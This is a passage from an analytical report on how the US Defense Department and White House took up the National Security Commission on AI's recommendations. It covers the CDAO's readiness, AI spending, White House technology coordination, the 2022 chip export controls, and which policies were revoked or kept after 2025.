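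In June 2021 Hicks announced the AI and Data Acceleration initiative, which sent two kinds of teams to all 11 commands. Operational data teams would organize each command's data, and "flyaway" teams of technical experts would then help automate its work. The initiative came three months after the Commission's final report and covered every command, so the Commission's influence is plausible. The recommendation counts as modified because the Commission wanted each command to have its own permanent developers, while Hicks sent specialists from the center to help commands with the systems they had. Visiting experts can clean up data and automate reports, but a command that depends on them has to wait for their help when its needs change.

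Hicks had told senators at her confirmation hearing that she wanted measurements to track the success of AI projects. But no readiness goals from 2021 appear to be public, and in December 2021 Congress ordered the department to write some. In November 2023, the CDAO published a strategy for adopting data and AI that describes the results the department wanted, such as better awareness of the battlefield and faster planning, but includes no public numerical targets. This evidence suggests that the department did not adopt the goals, although it may have internal ones.

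The department was already working on a joint network, called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to connect any sensor to any commander or weapon. The Commission noted that its proposal fitted existing work. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a strategy for the network in 2021, and Hicks signed the implementation plan in March 2022, a few months after the Commission's deadline. In February 2024 she announced that a first usable version existed. The CDAO had helped produce it by taking over and expanding experiments that Northern Command had begun. The department modified this recommendation by pursuing the same purpose through its own program and on a later schedule.

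### The money

Austin made the best-known financial promise on July 13, 2021, at a technology summit that the Commission hosted. He said the department would invest nearly $1.5 billion over five years to speed its adoption of AI. He tied the money to "the center's" efforts, meaning the JAIC's, though some press accounts said it was for DARPA, the agency that funds long-range military research.

The pledge has little to do with the Commission's target of $8 billion in annual spending on AI research. It averages $300 million a year, less than 4 percent of the target, and was for putting AI to use. Its total is similar to the $1.5 billion that the Commission estimated the department was already spending on AI research each year, but this is a coincidence.

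The department's requests for AI rose during the Biden years, from $874 million for fiscal 2022 to $1.1 billion for 2023 and $1.8 billion for both 2024 and 2025. These totals are hard to compare with the Commission's figures. The Commission's estimate of spending at the time was well above the department's number for the following year, so the two must have counted different things, and the public totals leave out classified programs. But even if the official figure for 2025 captured only half of the real amount, the administration would have requested less than half of the $8 billion the Commission wanted, though Congress could have added money.

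For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. Most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, so the request does not mean the department reached the research target a year late.

### Was the department ready by 2025?

GAO published three audits directly relevant to the foundations of readiness. The first, in March 2022, examined the department's AI strategies, its inventory of AI projects and how its offices worked together. GAO found that the strategies lacked some basic elements of a complete plan, including a full account of the resources needed, and that the department had no thorough process for listing its AI activities. The CDAO was only weeks old, so the audit mostly describes what the office inherited.

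The second audit, in June 2023, compared how the department and private companies buy AI. It found that the department had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force had none of their own. Guidance matters because AI is unlike most of what the military buys. The buyer has to settle who owns the training data and the model, and how the supplier will update the system after delivery, and an inexperienced contracting officer can easily leave these terms out of a contract. GAO recommended that the department and each of the three services develop guidance. The department agreed, but gaps in how the services buy AI persisted into 2026.

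In December 2023, with about a year left, GAO found that the department had not defined its civilian AI workforce or identified who belonged to it, so it could not say how many more people it needed. This finding counts most heavily of the three against readiness because it concerns the talent shortage, which Schmidt and colleagues had ranked as the greatest obstacle. The department accepted at least part of each of GAO's recommendations.

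None of the audits tested whether AI worked in the field, and a department with poor records may still have good systems. The CDAO's defenders can point to its experiments with the joint network and to Task Force Lima, which it formed in August 2023 to study the uses and risks of generative AI. In December 2024 the office followed the task force with a cell to field generative AI tools quickly, with about $100 million in funding. These steps were useful, but the cell began only weeks before 2025, and trying out promising tools falls far short of using AI throughout training, exercises and operations.

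The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt founded after the Commission closed, also described uneven progress. Its *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* praised several of the services but found that no single organization had the power to acquire new technology at scale, and it proposed a new combatant command to do so. SCSP has an interest in finding unfinished work, but it was the Commission's successor, and it did not regard the CDAO as the answer to the problem the Commission had raised.

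Access to computing was still a weak point at the end of 2025. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2025) argued that advanced chips were unevenly spread across the department, that nobody knew clearly who needed them, and that this kept many projects from growing beyond limited pilots. Groen had described similar fragmentation in 2021, when every service had its own development environment and some had several. He planned to connect them into one network. GovCIO Media's *Air Force Pushes ‘AI-First’ Strategy* also describes a recent plan to move the service beyond isolated pilot projects.

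This evidence indicates that the department missed the 2025 goal as the Commission defined it. By then it was using AI in many places and had an office with the authority to spread it further. But it lacked a way to count its AI workforce, common guidance for buying AI, and dependable access to computing, all among the foundations the Commission wanted in place first.

### The office after January 2025

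The CDAO lost people and rank in the first year of the Trump administration. Nearly all the staff of the Defense Digital Service resigned in the spring of 2025. That August, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. This put one official in charge of both early research and later adoption, which could reduce the handovers that Hicks's division of roles had required. It also added a layer of management between the chief officer and the deputy secretary. Getting such a layer removed for the JAIC had been one of the Commission's first successes.

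The office's work nevertheless expanded. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for advanced AI models. In December the department opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial models to its roughly three million military and civilian personnel. The site comes closer to the Commission's idea of general access than anything the department did before 2025, although access to chatbots is only a small part of what the Commission meant by readiness.

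Doug Matty, who led the CDAO for most of 2025, left in December, and Cameron Stanley succeeded him in January 2026. Hegseth's strategy, issued that month, gave the office seven "pace-setting" projects to advance, including drone swarms, AI agents for planning battles and wider use of GenAI.mil. Each project has a single accountable leader and must report progress every month.

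## White House technology policy: the rejected council and what was done instead

Hicks could reorganize the Defense Department, but policy on chips, visas and alliances involves many departments, and only the White House can settle their disagreements. The Commission wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council to do this and drafted the executive order to create it. The draft order appears in NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*. The Vice President would chair the council, which would have 15 other named members, including the secretaries of state, defense and commerce. A new Assistant to the President for Technology Competitiveness would lead the staff. "Assistant to the president" is the top rank for White House staff, so this official would have had the same rank as the national security adviser.

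The council would give the president a National Technology Strategy within a year and every year after that. The strategy would compare American industries with their rivals, set research priorities, and recommend incentives, export controls and hiring programs. The council would also align agencies' budgets with the strategy, in consultation with the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

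Three White House bodies already shared this work. The National Security Council (NSC) handles security, the National Economic Council handles the economy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (the science office) handles research. The NSC may see a limit on chip sales to China, for example, as a military advantage, while the National Economic Council may see lost revenue and the science office a threat to research ties. In its chapter summary, NSCAI complained that only the president and vice president could reconcile such views, which left "endless room for gadflies" to lobby the president. The proposed council would be a forum for settling these conflicts and would not replace any of the three bodies.

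Joe Biden never signed the order. House members from both parties introduced a bill to create the council by law, with Vice President Kamala Harris as chair (Albon, 2022, *Lawmakers propose technology competitiveness council to champion US innovation*). AIP's bill tracker, *Establish within the Executive Office of the President a Technology Competitiveness Council* (2022), lists no action on the bill after its introduction that June. An amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2022) would also have created the council, but it did not become law either. In January 2025 the Commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, still wanted the council and urged Donald Trump in *Future Tech Transition* (2025) to establish it within 100 days.

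### Who did the coordinating

Biden relied mainly on the NSC. He created the post of deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, which Anne Neuberger held, and Tarun Chhabra ran a technology directorate at the NSC. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) found that under both Trump and Biden, the White House had begun to exert more control over the Commerce Department bureau that writes export controls. The science office led on research policy. To carry out the 2022 chip subsidy law, Biden set up a steering council chaired jointly by the heads of the economic council, the NSC and the science office. This connected the three bodies the Commission had worried about, but only for that law.

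Jason Matheny, one of the 15 commissioners, also linked the NSC and the science office. In March 2021, days after the final report, he joined the White House with three titles across the two offices, according to CSET, the Georgetown research center he founded. The next month CNAS (2021), another Washington research institute, proposed a similar but broader post. A deputy national security adviser for technology would also report to the heads of the economic council and the science office, and would begin setting up new bodies to oversee how agencies carried out the policy. Matheny had no title at the economic council, and he left in mid-2022 to lead the research organization RAND. Two other commissioners took part-time advisory roles. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft joined the president's council of science advisers, and the investor Gilman Louie joined the board that advises the president on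 intelligence.

The administration does not appear to have publicly explained why it passed over the council the Commission proposed. Biden was willing to create new councils in general, and he established one on supply chains by executive order in June 2024, as Petersen (2024) reported in *Biden Administration Establishes Council Tasked With Ensuring Resilience of US Supply Chains*. He may have thought that the existing offices, with more staff and a new deputy adviser, could do the work.

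The Special Competitive Studies Project (2023) made the fullest case that the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office could not do the rejected council's job. It argued that daily crises crowd out long-range planning at the NSC, and that NSC staff avoid regular contact with companies for fear of appearing to favor some over others. It also argued that the science office has less standing with other agencies and sees the president less often. ITIF's *Establish a National Competitiveness Council* (2024), from a think tank that favors industrial policy, criticized the White House for having nobody focused specifically on competitiveness. The Hoover Institution (2023) found that the government lacked the means to weigh the costs and benefits of chip controls across agencies.

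One argument against the council is that its powers would have been limited. The draft order left existing lines of authority and the budget director's functions untouched, so the council could have written a strategy but could not have made anyone fund it. A council also depends on the president's interest. The Special Competitive Studies Project itself noted that the National Space Council, which Congress created by law in 1989, did not operate from 1993 to 2017. And even without a new council, Biden's existing staff produced the 2022 chip controls, probably the most consequential technology decision of his term. But those controls were a single policy, and the council was mainly supposed to produce a strategy each year that weighed such policies against one another. No such strategy appeared, so both the council and the strategy count as not taken up.

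### Sullivan's account and the alliances

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the administration's approach at the Commission's summit on July 13, 2021. According to the White House transcript, he described four efforts: investing in research and chipmaking, promoting democratic values, protecting American technology, and working with allies. He cited the Commission's report on the need to attract foreign talent, and noted that about nine in ten foreign students who earn AI doctorates in the United States take jobs there. Defense One observed that his remarks on privacy closely matched the Commission's. Sullivan did not mention the council the Commission had proposed, but he pointed to the new deputy adviser as proof that technology had become a higher priority in security policy.

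The Commission had suggested building a national strategy on talent, innovation, protecting American advantages, and leadership among allies. Sullivan's version moved closer to this list in September 2022, when he spoke to the Commission's successor. CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* lists investment in science, top technical talent and technology protection among his four pillars, and the fourth was alliances. The match is weak evidence of influence, since most people in the field would have chosen similar headings, but it does show that the administration agreed with the Commission's aims while rejecting the council it proposed.

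The Commission's recommendation of a single coalition of democracies on emerging technology counts as modified, because the administration worked through several partnerships instead. Sullivan told the summit that its efforts did not fit in "a single neat forum", and that a "modular approach" was more flexible and suited many allies better. The partnerships included the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, which first met in September 2021 and drew up a joint plan on AI standards, and a technology working group of the Quad (the United States, India, Australia and Japan). There were also separate partnerships with Britain, Japan and South Korea. Sullivan's argument is reasonable, because India and the EU have different interests and few allies matter for every technology. But with so many forums, nobody was responsible for coordinating their work.

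The State Department opened a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022 and an office for a special envoy on critical and emerging technology in January 2023. Seth Center, a former member of the Commission's staff, served as deputy envoy. Both offices did the diplomatic work the Commission had in mind, so its recommendation to reorganize the department counts as adopted, although officials had planned a cyber bureau before the Commission reported.

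### The chip controls of October 2022

The Commission considered export controls on AI software mostly useless, since so much of it was freely available. It preferred to control the machines that make advanced chips. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021) explains why: China was the world's largest importer of this equipment, with 29 percent of imports from 2014 to 2018, and none of the leading toolmakers was Chinese. The most important tools print circuit patterns on silicon with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and argon fluoride immersion machines, an older kind, can still make chips of the 16-nanometer generation and newer. The Commission wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to deny nearly all licenses to ship either kind to China. It hoped this would help keep the United States two generations ahead.

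In a September speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the earlier target of staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The Commerce Department issued the new rules three weeks later, on October 7, 2022.

| Subject | The Commission's advice | The October 2022 rules |
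|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Deny licenses for EUV and immersion machines, together with Japan and the Netherlands | License needed for American tools and parts going to advanced Chinese plants, before any allied agreement |
| AI chips | Allow sales if the seller certifies that the chips will not serve human rights abuses and reports sales quarterly | License needed above a performance threshold, with denial the normal answer |
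| American personnel | Not part of the equipment proposal | License needed to support advanced Chinese chip plants |
| Chips made abroad | Help allies to write their own controls | American rules also cover certain chips that foreign plants make with American technology |

A Chinese plant counted as advanced if it made processors at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or memory chips beyond set limits. This threshold was close to the Commission's. Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition* notes that the chip limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, which companies used to train large AI models. The Commission had warned that "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" could badly damage the American industry. The rules did not cover ordinary phone or laptop chips, so officials could argue that they had heeded the warning. But they turned the Commission's certification scheme for AI chips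 into something close to a ban.

The allies joined in 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect on July 23, and Dutch controls on advanced immersion lithography machines followed on September 1. American companies therefore faced restrictions nine to eleven months before their Japanese and Dutch competitors did. The delay also gave Chinese companies time to buy equipment. China's share of system sales at ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for immersion machines, roughly doubled between 2022 and 2023.

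In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made using immersion lithography machines. This supports the Commission's view that export controls on EUV machines alone were too narrow. Taiwan's TSMC was by then making 3-nanometer chips, two generations ahead, but the Commission had wanted American factories to hold that lead.

Critics of the controls argue that they pushed China to build its own equipment industry. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* dates China's drive for independence in chipmaking tools to long before the controls. This weakens the objection but does not refute it, because controls can give Chinese plants a reason to buy local tools they would otherwise have avoided.

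The allied equipment controls count as adopted, though they came late and their licensing was less uniform than the Commission wanted. The Commission deserves only part of the credit, since the Dutch had been blocking EUV sales to China since 2019 under American pressure. The AI chip recommendation counts as modified, because officials adopted a much stricter rule than the reporting rule the Commission had proposed.

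Biden's Commerce Department tightened the export rules in October 2023, after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China, and again in December 2024. In January 2025 it added a framework that limited chip exports to most of the world, along with new checks for chip manufacturers (CSIS, 2025). Trump ordered a search for loopholes in export controls on his first day back in office, but his administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the worldwide framework. That December he said Nvidia could sell its H200, a stronger chip than the H100, to approved customers in China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to review such sales case by case, with conditions on security and use. Conditional sales are closer to the Commission's 2021 proposal than Biden's near-ban was, although the H200 is far more powerful than any chip on sale then.

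The equipment controls proved more durable. At a House hearing in November 2025, a former White House official argued for stronger controls in *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* described large gaps in the existing rules.

The Commission wanted to combine controls with talks. It proposed a regular, high-level science and technology dialogue with China, led by the State Department, on shared problems such as climate change and disease and on disputes over data and intellectual property. It wanted this dialogue kept separate from talks on military AI, so that ordinary political quarrels would not disrupt the military talks. No such dialogue began, though the two governments held one meeting on AI risks in May 2024 and renewed their 1979 science agreement for five years that December. The renewed agreement covers only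 basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, which were the subject of the proposed dialogue.

### Talent and the government's own use of AI

Some of the Commission's immigration advice needed no new law. The Commission wanted officials to make the O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, easier for AI specialists to obtain, and to revive a rule that admits foreign entrepreneurs. The Department of Homeland Security adopted both recommendations, restoring the entrepreneur rule in May 2021 and issuing more favorable O-1 guidance for scientists and engineers in January 2022. The Commission also wanted more green cards, but these required legislation that Congress did not pass.

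In August 2021, the administration launched the US Digital Corps, which hired people early in their careers for two-year, full-time fellowships. The Commission had proposed a similarly named National Reserve Digital Corps, in which experienced technologists would keep their private jobs and work for the government at least 38 days a year, similar to the military reserve. The fellowship gave agencies new staff but no way to call on senior experts for a few weeks, so the reserve proposal counts as not taken up. The Commission also proposed a Digital Service Academy, a degree-granting university for future civil servants, which VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* lists beside the reserve corps. The academy needed money and legal authority from Congress, and nobody built it.

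Biden's broadest measure was Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. Much of it dealt with the safety of commercial AI, which had become a bigger political concern since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. For the government's own AI, it required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, whose duties OMB set out in March 2024. The order also created a White House AI Council, led by a deputy chief of staff. It oversaw the order's many tasks but was no substitute for the council the Commission had proposed, because it dealt only with AI and wrote no national strategy.

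The order also required the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers who cannot afford their own. The Commission had called for the full resource. The pilot opened in January 2024 with ten other agencies and 25 outside partners, and it relied heavily on computing that companies contributed. The recommendation counts as modified because a permanent resource would need much more money from Congress.

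Biden's national security memorandum on AI followed on October 24, 2024. Sullivan called it the country's first strategy for using AI in national security and managing its risks. It directed agencies to speed up visas, protect chip supply chains, share computing resources and make it easier to buy from AI companies that had not worked with the government before. It also made foreign threats to American AI companies a top intelligence priority. A companion framework prohibited some uses of AI, set safeguards for risky ones, and extended the requirement for chief AI officers to the security agencies. The Commission had wanted full-time leads on responsible AI, but OMB's rules had let agencies name a chief AI officer who already had another job. That recommendation therefore counts as modified across the government, as it does within the Defense Department.

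The memorandum addressed much of the Commission's advice on AI in security agencies, but it came more than three and a half years after the final report. Agencies had less than three months to carry it out before Biden left office.

### What Trump revoked and kept

Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025. Three days later, he ordered officials to review everything done under it and gave OMB 60 days to revise its AI memos, according to Axios' *Trump signs AI and tech executive orders* (2025). He was more selective about the programs.

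| Measure | What happened after January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | Kept; OMB replaced its memos in April 2025 but left the posts in place |
| Research-computing pilot | Kept; the National Science Foundation sought an operator for a longer-term center in 2025 |
| 2024 national security memorandum | Replaced by Trump's memorandum of June 2026 |
| US-EU Trade and Technology Council | Apparently dormant, with no ministerial meeting on record since April 2024 |
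| Quad technology work | Kept among the group's four priorities in July 2025 |
| State Department cyber bureau | Kept in reduced form; some of its security work went to a new bureau in 2025 |
| US Digital Corps | Unclear; the administration announced a similar two-year program, the US Tech Force, in December 2025 |
| Easier visas for specialists | Partly offset by a $100,000 charge on many new H-1B work visas, imposed in September 2025 |

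Trump has not created the council the Commission proposed either, as far as the public record shows. He appointed a special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his January 2025 order, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, assigned a national AI plan to that adviser, the head of the science office and the national security adviser. According to the House Science Committee (2026), the science office led the work on the plan, which came out in July 2025, and was to oversee it. The special adviser resembles the assistant to the president that the Commission wanted, but the post covered only AI and cryptocurrency, while the Commission wanted one official to weigh AI against all other technologies.
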